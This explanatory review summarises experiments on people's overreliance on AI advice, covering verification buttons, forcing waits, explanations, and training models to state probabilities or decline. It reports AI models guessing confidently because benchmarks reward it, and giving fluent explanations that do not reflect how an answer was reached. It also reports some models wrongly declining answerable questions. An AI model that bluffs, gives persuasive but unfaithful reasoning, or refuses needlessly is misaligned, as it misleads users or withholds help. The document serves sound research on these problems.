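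The reminder worked best on the logic questions and took almost no time. Its effect there was the only significant improvement in the experiment (p = 0.04) by Bo and colleagues' own measure, the ratio between the two rates of following. With three interventions and two tasks, one such result could easily be chance, and the reminder made little difference on the bean task. Participants also saw it only four times. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a warning that appears under every answer, as hospital staff do with repeated false alarms. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on whether people notice false answers. They found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects, and that features that make checking easier worked more reliably.

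### A way to check beside the chat

A verification tool can give people new information, whereas a pause only gives them time to think. Liao and Sundar's *Chat but Verify* tested such a tool with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new health assistant. Each participant chose a question from a list and got a false answer, such as that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. The assistant was either highly conversational or less so. Participants also had one of four displays: no verification tool, a small warning icon, a button they could click to check the answer, or a button they had to click before going on.

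People trusted the false answers more when the assistant was more conversational. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, the icon alone did not change this, and trust fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of those with the optional button clicked it. Some of them may have been more sceptical to begin with, a problem that the compulsory button avoids. Since every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether the tool helped people tell true answers from false ones.

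Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, with a button beside it that opened a Google search. A browser extension recorded which pages people visited. Of the participants, 82 looked at ordinary web pages for every question and 63 for none. People who trusted chatbots checked less, but participants overall were as likely to check a right answer as a wrong one.

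Visiting ordinary web pages did not predict accuracy either, though consulting another AI source did. The questions were unusually hard to check. Yazan and colleagues chose questions on which web sources conflict and took the chatbot's wrong answers from common misleading search results, so a search could easily lead people to the same mistake. Searching would probably help more with everyday questions, but only if people searched when the answer was wrong.

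The experiment also compared a neutral chatbot with a warm one that used emojis and emotional language. Warmth roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer. It raised agreement with right answers almost as much, although that effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). A friendly style seems to make people accept more answers of both kinds, so making chatbots colder would reduce overreliance without necessarily helping users tell right answers from wrong ones.

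For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), Liu, Zhou and colleagues planted errors in a chatbot's answers and recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who solved a quiz, summarised an article and planned a trip. People who avoided the errors read the task carefully at the start. They checked the chatbot's answer, then worked more independently and often edited text after pasting it. People who accepted the errors tended to skip the initial reading, paste whole sections and keep returning to the chatbot's answers. Some hesitated over a false statement and asked the chatbot about it, but still accepted it.

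The last habit gives a reason for caution about follow-up questions, which the workshop for French pupils encouraged. Follow-up questions can fix an incomplete prompt, but a model that has made an error may repeat it when asked again. The other habits are harder to turn into advice. People who read the task first may notice more errors because they are careful, and making everyone read first would not necessarily make them careful.

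### When errors are rare

Requiring users to check every answer takes effort each time but can prevent overreliance only when the answer is wrong. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies in which Louise David and colleagues found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of the statements in information-seeking chats contain something worth checking, so checking them all is unrealistic.

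The meal experiment gives a rough idea of how the downside of making users check grows. Suppose a 30-second wait makes people 16 points less likely to accept a wrong answer, as the forcing steps did on average. Suppose also that forcing raises the rate of right choices by 19 points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 5 points when the AI is right.

| Share of answers that are wrong | Waiting time for each wrong acceptance prevented | Change in right choices per 100 answers |
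|---|---|---|
| 25% | 12.5 minutes | +1.0 |
| 10% | 31 minutes | −2.6 |
| 5% | 63 minutes | −3.8 |
| 1% | 5.2 hours | −4.8 |

On these figures, forcing reduces the number of right choices once the AI is wrong less than about 21% of the time. The exact threshold is uncertain because the 5-point loss comes from rounded averages and may partly be due to chance. The table also assumes that people respond to the five-hundredth wait as they did to the first. This assumption favors forcing, because people have good reason to stop using the wait to think if nearly every wait ends with a right answer.

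Buçinca and colleagues therefore propose forcing steps only in the small fraction of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. Spillner and colleagues suggest asking users for a first answer only when the AI's confidence is low. Liu and colleagues suggest stepping in when a user's behaviour points to overreliance, such as pasting long passages unread. None of them tested these proposals.

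In the earlier example, a model is right 95% of the time and marks a fifth of its answers as doubtful, and 21% of those are wrong. Adding the wait only to the doubtful answers would still cover 84% of the errors, and the waiting time for each wrong acceptance prevented would fall from 63 minutes to about 15. But the number of right choices would hardly change, because at an error rate of 21% the gains and losses from forcing users to wait roughly cancel out. So even a wait limited to doubtful answers would be worthwhile only where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

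## Explanations, and why they can raise trust in wrong answers

An explanation might give users a reason to doubt a wrong answer, because they can check it for a false premise or a step that doesn't follow. This works only if wrong answers tend to come with worse reasons than right ones. That may not hold, because the reasons a model shows need not reflect how it reached the answer.

Early experiments seemed to support the idea, because people who got AI advice with explanations made better decisions than people working alone. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the AI in these experiments was usually far more accurate than the people. In one experiment, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews got 51% right alone and 75% with explained advice, while the AI alone got 87%. With a gap that large, people could improve just by following the AI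 more often.

Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. More than 1,600 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Those with AI help all saw a recommendation and the system's confidence in it. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks. For beer reviews, people with AI help got 89% right without an explanation and 88% with one. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right but lowered it when the AI was wrong, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

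### Medical students and GPT-4o

*When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in an experiment with 257 medical students in China, who made 3,855 decisions. Each student read 15 cases and divided 100 percentage points among five drugs, according to how likely each was to be the right prescription. They then saw advice from GPT-4o and could change their numbers. GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time, and the students had averaged 62% on similar questions beforehand. Half of the students got a short medical explanation with the advice. The advice was either a single recommended drug or two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%.

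The table shows the average probability that students gave to the correct drug after seeing the advice.

| Format of the advice | Right advice: without → with explanation | Wrong advice: without → with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Both formats together | 87.4% → 93.7% | 14.3% → 9.4% |
| One recommended drug | 89.0% → 95.6% | 10.4% → 7.3% |
| Two drugs with probabilities | 85.7% → 91.7% | 18.2% → 11.6% |

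Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. The advice was right 73% of the time, so explanations raised accuracy overall by about 3.3 points (0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9).

Most of the damage from wrong advice probably came from the advice itself. Even without an explanation, students who got wrong advice gave the correct drug only 14.3% of their points, less than the 20% it would have received from an even split. Some of these cases may have been harder, though. Explanations also made students more certain, meaning they concentrated their points on fewer drugs, whether the advice was right or wrong.

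### Why a wrong answer can come with a good argument

Khanna and colleagues attribute the harm to a mismatch between how models write explanations and how people read them. A language model writes an explanation to fit the answer it has given, and it can produce equally fluent medical reasoning for a right drug and a wrong one. Readers take a good argument as a sign that the answer is true, which is often sensible with human advisers because they tend to hesitate and hedge when unsure.

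In Khanna and colleagues' mathematical model, a persuasive explanation multiplies the weight that a reader gives to the recommendation. Suppose a student thinks drug B has a 30% chance of being right, and the AI then recommends B. If the AI is right 73% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the other four drugs, it recommends B with probability 0.73 when B is right and 0.27 / 4 = 0.0675 when it is not. By Bayes' rule, the student should now give B a probability of

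(0.30 × 0.73) / (0.30 × 0.73 + 0.70 × 0.0675) ≈ 82%.

If an explanation doubles the weight the student gives the recommendation, their probability for B rises to 90%, as though the AI were right 84% of the time. The probability left for the other four drugs falls from 18% to 10%. The student has therefore given the right answer 8 more points if it is B, but nearly half too little probability if it is one of the others.

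Khanna and colleagues also ran the same calculation in reverse, using how far students moved their numbers to work out how accurate the students seemed to think the AI was. Without explanations, students treated right advice as if the AI were 84% accurate and wrong advice as if it were 76% accurate. With explanations, these figures rose to 88% and 79%. Both groups gave wrong advice somewhat less weight than right advice, and the gap was about the same with explanations (9 points) as without (8).

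Khanna and colleagues also conclude that explanations made students worse at telling right advice from wrong. Their evidence is that explanations increased the shift towards the recommended drug by 7.7 points when the advice was wrong and by 2.3 points when it was right. But students had less room to move towards a right recommendation, because many already favoured the right drug. The results fit a simpler account: explanations made students follow all advice more closely and hardly changed how well they could tell right from wrong.

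The model assumes that explanations for right and wrong answers are equally persuasive. Nobody asked the students to rate the explanations, so those for wrong answers may have been a little weaker but still persuaded people.

### Probabilities did not cancel the effect

Explanations of wrong advice lowered students' accuracy by 6.6 points when the AI gave two drugs with probabilities, and by 3.1 points when it gave a single recommendation. Khanna and colleagues had expected the two-drug format to protect students from bad explanations, because it showed that the AI was unsure. They suggest that readers may lose that doubt when they read an explanation. In one case, GPT-4o gave atorvastatin a 70% chance and fenofibrate 30%, then explained why drugs like atorvastatin should take priority for a patient with a history of heart disease. A reader convinced by this explanation may stop considering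 fenofibrate.

Students who got wrong advice with an explanation still did better if they also saw probabilities (11.6% against 7.3%), so this result doesn't show that probabilities are harmful. The students who saw probabilities lost more accuracy because they had more to lose, perhaps partly because the second drug was sometimes the correct one. Judging by the published standard errors, the difference between the two losses could also be due to chance.

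### Who loses most, and the case for explaining selectively

Explanations did the most harm to students who had first chosen the correct drug and then got wrong advice. These students still gave the correct drug 35.7% of the time without an explanation, but only 21.3% of the time with one. Explanations helped students who had started with the wrong drug and got right advice by about as much, raising their rate of correct answers from 74.6% to 88.4%.

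Khanna and colleagues also divided the students by their initial accuracy and confidence. Less accurate but confident students benefited most from explanations, gaining 14.9 points when the advice was right and losing 3.7 when it was wrong. More accurate but unsure students gained 3.6 and lost 12.4, for a net loss of 0.7 points. This comparison was exploratory, and a net loss that small is indistinguishable from zero. But it suggests that expertise, which protected the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, may offer less protection to people who doubt themselves, because a good argument can lead them to abandon correct answers.

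One remedy would be to explain only some of the advice. Khanna and colleagues estimate a gain of 4.4 points from giving explanations only when the model is confident, and 4.7 from giving them only to less accurate students, compared with 3.3 from explaining everything. These figures are modelled from the experiment's results, and no students worked under either selective policy.

The estimates also have a flaw. They are average gains among the cases that would still get an explanation, which is 52% of cases under the first policy and half of the students under the second. The rest would gain nothing. Averaged over everyone, each policy gains between 2 and 2.5 points, less than explaining everything. (The published dollar values have a separate problem. Khanna and colleagues value the gain from explaining everything at $1.82 billion a year, but their assumptions of 500 million diagnoses and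 $11,000 per error give about $182 billion.)

Explaining only confident advice also works only if the model is more confident when it is right. GPT-4o was right 74.4% of the time when it was confident enough for its advice to be explained, barely more than its 73% overall.

Even with better confidence estimates, withholding explanations may help for only a few answers. If explanations always raise accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice is right and lower it by 4.9 points when the advice is wrong, they raise average accuracy whenever the advice is right more than 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9), or about 44%, of the time. The doubtful answers in the earlier example about checking were right 79% of the time, far above this threshold. An answer below the threshold is more likely to be wrong than right, and the model might do better to withhold the answer itself. For the accurate but unsure students, however,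 the threshold is about 78%, so the case for selective explanation is stronger for people like them.

Bansal and colleagues tested a form of selective explanation. When their system's confidence in its verdict on a review was below the median, it highlighted the evidence for both that verdict and the opposite one. People then agreed with the system less often, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve. In both sets of reviews, 18 of the 25 low-confidence recommendations were right, so people who became more doubtful could easily reject good advice.

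### Trust, responsibility and the form of the explanation

Explanations may also change who people think is responsible for a decision. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether each of 12 used cars was worth more or less than $15,000. Participants answered, saw an AI system's verdict and could then change their answer. About half also saw how much features of the car had pushed the verdict up or down. The researchers had altered some of the data so that the AI was right only half the time.

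On average, participants gave up 1.0 right answers to follow wrong advice and corrected 0.6 wrong answers by following right advice. People who saw explanations found the system somewhat more transparent. Those who found it more transparent tended to trust its competence more and to hold it more responsible for the outcome, and both attitudes were associated with giving up more right answers. But among people with similar trust and similar views about responsibility, those who found the system more transparent gave up fewer right answers. This suggests that understanding a verdict can help people resist it when it is wrong, unless that understanding also makes them defer to the system.

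The evidence for this chain of effects is weak. The researchers randomly assigned only the explanations and asked about trust and responsibility after the task, so some people might have held the AI responsible because they had often deferred to it. Seeing explanations correlated only slightly (0.105) with the number of right answers people gave up, and a correlation that small could easily be chance in a group of this size.

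The form of an explanation may matter too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective. The study's guidelines defined effective praise as specific and recognising effort instead of talent. GPT-4 provided a verdict, which was right 80% of the time. In some rounds people also saw its written reasoning, highlighted words in the tutor's message, or both.

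When GPT-4's verdict was wrong, people made the same mistake in 71% of cases without an explanation, 77% with written reasoning and 72% with highlighting. Across all the rounds with AI advice, only written reasoning significantly increased overreliance. It also reduced underreliance, so it mostly made people follow more of the advice. Neither form of explanation significantly changed overall accuracy, and each added roughly five seconds to decisions that otherwise took six or seven.

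Highlighting may have left more of the judgement to the reader, since it marked words without giving an argument for a conclusion. But it isn't always safer, as highlighted words lowered accuracy on beer reviews in Bansal and colleagues' experiment when the system's verdict was wrong.

### Explanations that make checking easier

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that explanations often fail because checking them can take as much effort as doing the task, which leaves people little reason to check. Explanations should reduce overreliance when the task is hard and they make errors easy to find.

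They tested this in five studies with 731 people, using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI chose the right exit 80% of the time. In some conditions, it also showed the path to its chosen exit, which went through a wall whenever the exit was wrong. Participants first practised with feedback, so they could learn that the AI made mistakes and what those mistakes looked like.

Highlighting the path did not clearly change overreliance in mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25 squares, but reduced it in mazes of 50 by 50. Small mazes were easy to solve without help, whereas tracing a highlighted path through a large maze was much quicker than solving it. Written directions such as "left, up, right" did not reduce overreliance even in large mazes. They described the same path, but people had to work out where each step led.

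Fewer people accepted the error when it was easier to see. In one version, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 participants who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. That group is too small to show that overreliance would always disappear, but the result is evidence against the idea that people defer to AI whatever it shows them.

The rule for when checking is worthwhile explains much of this pattern. Suppose the AI is wrong one time in five, solving a maze takes 3 minutes, and tracing a highlighted path takes 15 seconds. Solving the maze to check the AI is worthwhile only if an error would waste more than 15 minutes, but tracing the path is worthwhile if an error would waste more than 75 seconds. In another of the studies, people relied less on wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the final study, people could solve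 mazes alone for a set payment or accept less money to have the AI's help. They valued that help more when the maze was harder and when the explanation was simpler, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023).

In a maze, unlike in many real questions, a path that reaches an exit without crossing a wall proves that the exit is right, so every wrong answer had to come with a visible flaw. A medical explanation can contain only true statements and still support the wrong drug, for instance by giving too much weight to one symptom. Checking it may require the knowledge that the reader wanted from the model. The maze and medical results are therefore compatible. Explanations helped people reject wrong answers in large mazes because they exposed the errors, and probably failed to help in the medical cases because they rarely exposed them.

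### Checking claims against evidence

Fact-checking lies between the two. A reader can compare an explanation with the evidence it cites, but may still have to weigh conflicting documents. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict of true or false, the system's certainty in that verdict, and two documents participants could open on the same screen. Half the verdicts were wrong. Participants decided whether to use each verdict or do more research.

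One group saw an explanation of the verdict. For example, for the claim that a windmill never produces as much energy as it takes to build, it quoted a passage saying that a well-placed windmill could do so within three years. A second group saw an explanation of the system's uncertainty, which showed where the documents agreed or conflicted with the claim or with each other. A third saw no explanation.

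| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used right verdicts | 76.1% | 71.4% | 72.8% |
| Used wrong verdicts | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Discernment | 36.6 points | 39.3 points | 37.3 points |
| Opened all the evidence | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in how often people used the verdicts were not statistically significant, so the slight apparent advantage of explaining uncertainty over explaining the verdict is not good evidence that it works better. Some participants found the uncertainty explanations contradictory or confusing. The windmill example shows why, since it listed reasons for both more and less certainty with no indication of how they combined.

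Explanations changed how much evidence people read. If they made checking easier, as Vasconcelos and colleagues recommend, the benefit seems to have been that people read less, rather than that they made fewer errors. One participant wrote that "by reading the explanations I could spot errors in the AI's logic", but people without explanations did about as well by reading the documents. This resembles the result for small mazes, where people could check the answer easily enough without help.

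Discernment was high in all three groups compared with most of the experiments described so far. Warren and colleagues attribute much of this to the evidence being one click away. They may be right, but every group had the evidence, so the experiment can't show what difference it made. Caution was also easy, because participants could reject a verdict by asking for more research, without doing the research or finding the right answer themselves.

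### Showing the model's reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can show these steps to users as a reasoning trace. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, distinguishes an explanation's plausibility from its faithfulness. Plausibility is how coherent and understandable people find the explanation, and faithfulness is how well it reflects the model's actual computation. A trace can be plausible without being faithful, and it may then give users unjustified confidence or mislead them about why the model gave its answer.

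Even a trace that faithfully records the model's reasoning could contain a mistake that the reader cannot recognise. Conversely, a valid path through a maze proves that the exit is right, even if the AI found that exit in some other way. To check a single answer, users mainly need steps they can verify. Faithfulness matters more when they want to judge the model itself, for example to learn whether it relied on an irrelevant detail that could mislead it again.

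Showing a trace could help or hurt. It may include doubts and abandoned attempts that a polished explanation leaves out, and these could warn readers much as a human adviser's hesitation does. But a long trace takes more effort to check, as the written directions through the maze did, and length alone can make an answer more convincing.

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, hints worked well on the logic questions but badly on the bean questions. These results are only indirect evidence about reasoning traces, because readers had to finish the hints' reasoning themselves. Readers don't have to do this when a trace appears beside a finished answer, so they could skip the trace or take its length as a sign of care.

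### When explanations help

An explanation is most likely to help users reject a wrong answer when they can quickly spot the error, such as a path that goes through a wall or a sum that doesn't add up. A misquotation can also be easy to spot if users have the original. Explanations are much less likely to help with a forecast or a choice between two reasonable treatments, where accurate facts can still lead to a wrong conclusion.

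Users also have to know enough to recognise the error. In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, when the AI's advice on book reviews was wrong, explanations raised users' accuracy by about 5 points, whereas they lowered it on the other two tasks. Most people working alone had judged those reviews correctly, so the AI's mistakes were probably easy to see. The effect of larger payments in the maze study suggests that users also need a reason to check the advice.

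When users can't check an explanation, it may still improve their decisions by persuading them to follow a model that is usually right. The medical students gained 3.3 points this way. But such gains depend on the model's accuracy, and users become no better at catching its mistakes.

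## Training a model to state its uncertainty or decline to answer

Users who can't check an answer could still avoid many errors if the model declined to answer when it was likely to be wrong, or gave a reliable probability that its answer was correct. Models often do neither, partly because of how they are usually trained and tested.

### Why models guess

Developers first train a language model to predict text from a huge collection of documents (pretraining), then train it further to be a useful assistant (post-training). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that false statements arise in pretraining and survive post-training for different reasons.

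A model learns patterns in pretraining, but many facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so a model that has rarely or never seen the date can only make a plausible guess. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates. Their mathematical analysis implies that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This extends a result from Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). A finished assistant could still avoid such errors by learning to say "I don't know".

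Kalai and colleagues argue that models often don't learn to admit uncertainty because most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 questions and has a 10% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It scores 60 if it declines the other 40, while guessing gives it an average of 64 points and 36 wrong answers. They examined ten popular benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but could still score that response below an answer containing a false statement.

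Developers often use the same scoring in training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to give those that earn a higher reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that developers usually train models to reason by rewarding only right answers, so a lucky guess earns the same reward as real knowledge.

Models are also commonly trained on people's ratings or comparisons of answers. If raters can't check a claim, they may prefer the version that sounds sure. *Know Your Limits* (2024), a survey of research on abstention, describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." made people less confident in a system and less willing to accept its answers. If raters react in the same way, training on their ratings will discourage such phrases even where the doubt is justified. But Kalai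 and colleagues cite evidence that training on human feedback made models less likely to repeat conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

### A rule for when to answer

Kalai and colleagues propose taking points away for wrong answers and telling the model how many. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence that the test requires. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its average score from answering is

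*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Answering is better than declining when *p* − (1 − *p*)*t*/(1 − *t*) is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − *t*) gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. The model should therefore answer only if its chance of being right, *p*, exceeds *t*.

For example, if *t* is 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% sure would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should decline. The table shows the average score from answering under four thresholds.

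| Required confidence (*t*) | Cost of a wrong answer | 60% sure | 80% sure | 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

The top row is ordinary grading, which does not penalize wrong guesses. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do, which the user usually knows better than the model. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold in the instructions. The same model could then give its best guess to someone in a pub quiz and decline to answer the same question for someone writing a reference book. Without a stated threshold, developers have to choose one level of caution for everyone.

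Kalai and colleagues also want this scoring added to the benchmarks that developers already compete on. A separate hallucination test would help less, because a cautious model would still lose points on all the other benchmarks. They leave open whether existing models can adjust their answers to a stated threshold.

*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) adds a penalty for wrong answers during training. In one of its examples, a logic puzzle, the model answered wrongly 62.5% of the time with no penalty and 4.7% of the time with a penalty of 1. In one response with the penalty, the model ran into a contradiction in its reasoning and concluded that it didn't know. A model that declined every question would never be wrong, so showing that a model declines in the right cases also requires counting the right answers it gives up.

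### Training a model to state a probability

A model that states a probability with its answer lets the user decide whether to rely on it, a decision the model makes for the user when it declines to answer. To teach a model to state honest probabilities, developers need a penalty that is smallest, on average, when the stated probability is the true one. The squared error, also called the Brier score, has this property.

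Suppose an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states a probability *q*. The penalty is (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and *q*² if it is wrong. On average it is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

The model can't change the last term by stating a different probability, and the first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*. If an answer is 70% likely to be right, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 70%, 0.25 for stating 50% and 0.30 for stating 100%. Without the squaring, the penalty would be the distance between the stated probability and the outcome. The average penalty would then be 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the model would learn to exaggerate.

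The squared error has a loophole when developers use it alone. A model could give an absurd answer, state a probability of 0%, and never lose anything. Damani and colleagues close the loophole by combining the penalty with the usual reward for correctness:

reward = *c* − (*q* − *c*)², where *c* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

A right answer stated with 100% confidence scores 1, and a wrong one stated with 100% confidence scores −1. A model that states the true probability *p* that its answer is right scores *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*² on average. This is 0.81 for an answer that is 90% likely to be right, 0.36 for one that is 60% likely, and 0 for an absurd answer that has no chance of being right. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its true probability.

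A logarithmic penalty for dishonest probabilities does not work in this combination. It is also smallest when the stated probability is true, but it grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in a wrong answer. A model would earn an average of about −0.07 for an answer that is 60% likely to be right, so it would do better to give the absurd answer and earn 0.

Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using 20,000 questions that required it to combine facts from several paragraphs. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, so the model often lacked the information it needed. They trained one version with a reward for right answers only and another with the combined reward. They tested both on the same kind of question and on six unfamiliar question sets, including trivia, mathematics and science.

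| | Before training | Reward for right answers only | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: right answers | 39.7% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Familiar: calibration error | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Familiar: discrimination | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Unfamiliar: right answers | 53.3% | 53.9% | 56.2% |
| Unfamiliar: calibration error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Unfamiliar: discrimination | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

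A discrimination score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The combined reward greatly improved calibration on familiar questions with almost no loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar questions, the stated probabilities were still off by an average of 21 percentage points, about half the error before training. Rewarding only right answers made calibration on those questions slightly worse.

Discrimination improved much less than calibration. On familiar questions the model's probabilities were almost perfectly calibrated, but a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one only 69% of the time, a score of 0.69. The marks in the earlier example about checking scored about 0.84, so a user who checked the least confident fifth of this model's answers would miss a larger share of the errors than in that example.

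A simpler signal, the average probability that the ordinary reasoning version gave to the words of its answer, was slightly better at telling right answers from wrong ones on the familiar questions. Its discrimination there was 0.72, although its calibration error was 0.36. On unfamiliar questions its discrimination fell to 0.60, below the 0.68 of the version with the combined reward.

In a second set of tests, on mathematics, the combined reward cut calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10. Damani and colleagues also tried showing the model written analyses of uncertainty from a larger model before this training. That gave the best calibration, but the model then answered far fewer unfamiliar questions correctly. All these results come from one small model, and larger ones may respond differently.

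*RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the squared error, but draws on the model's stated confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. This could help when a plausible answer depends on a doubtful step. Both methods need questions whose answers developers can mark as right or wrong. Users also ask for advice on careers, illnesses and contracts, where there may be no agreed answer to train on, so calibration there depends on how well the training carries over.

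### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures guessing with its AA-Omniscience benchmark. The current version has 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health, business and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model answered wrongly, answered only partly or declined. A model that always guesses and never gives a partial answer scores 100%, and one that declines whenever it would have been wrong scores 0%.

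OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and its GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November. Both were set to maximum effort, which allows the most reasoning before answering. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort. It gave 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

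The next table converts the October rates into shares of all questions, because a rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of a model's answers are wrong. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 are estimates based on its rate and its net score of 48 (the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones).

| | Gemini 4 Argon | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 4% | 11% | 50% |
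| Right | 48% | 58% | about 65% |
| Wrong | 2% | 5% | about 17% |
| Declined or partly answered | 50% | 37% | about 17% |
| Right, as a share of right and wrong answers | 96% | 93% | about 79% |

Someone who accepted every full answer would be wrong about one time in five with Claude Opus 5.5 and one time in 24 with Gemini 4 Argon, but Argon would not fully answer half of their questions. The questions are deliberately hard, and Artificial Analysis removed many that most models could already answer, so error rates in everyday use are probably lower. The measure also assumes that a model should have declined every question it got wrong, but even a perfectly calibrated model that answered only when it was at least 90% sure would get up to a tenth of its answers wrong.

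Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. On the previous version of the benchmark, GPT-6 Astra got 63% of the questions right with a hallucination rate of 51%, and Gemini 4 Argon got 50% right with a rate of 15%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Astra therefore answered about 19% of the questions wrong, and Argon 7.5%. With no penalty for wrong answers, Astra leads by 63 points to 50. With a penalty of one point, as in the published net score, they are almost level at 43 and 42. With a penalty of three points, which corresponds to *t* = 0.75, Argon leads by about 28 to 6. Astra might do better if its instructions stated the penalty, as Kalai and colleagues propose.

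A model can guess less without giving fewer right answers. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the improvement did not reduce accuracy. Benchmark scoring can't fully explain why models guess, since rates range from 4% to 59% among models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete on many of the same tests. Benchmarks give all three developers a reason to let models guess, but each still decides how much guessing to allow.

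Some of the incentives have changed too. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark, it made the same criticism of right-or-wrong grading as Kalai and colleagues, and found that all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. Artificial Analysis now includes the benchmark in its overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives 10% of the index to the share of right answers and 5% to a low hallucination rate. With those weights, a model with Gemini 4 Carbon's results would raise its score by answering one more question only if its answer had more than a 58% chance of being right.

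Hallucination rates can vary widely between sources. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's announcement first gave GPT-6 Astra a rate of 4.2% and later the same day gave 2%. Neither figure contradicts the 51% from Artificial Analysis, because a rate depends on the questions asked and on what the wrong answers are divided by.

### When models decline for the wrong reasons

A cautious model can decline questions it would have answered correctly. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but wrongly declined 57% of the questions that had an answer.

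Simply giving models the option to decline can make them do so. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) collected questions on which models chose "Unknown" when it was an option, then asked them again without it. The models got about 66% right, where guessing would have given 50%. They would get that score if they knew about a third of the answers and guessed the rest. When asked why they had abstained, the models nearly always answered that the question was unanswerable.

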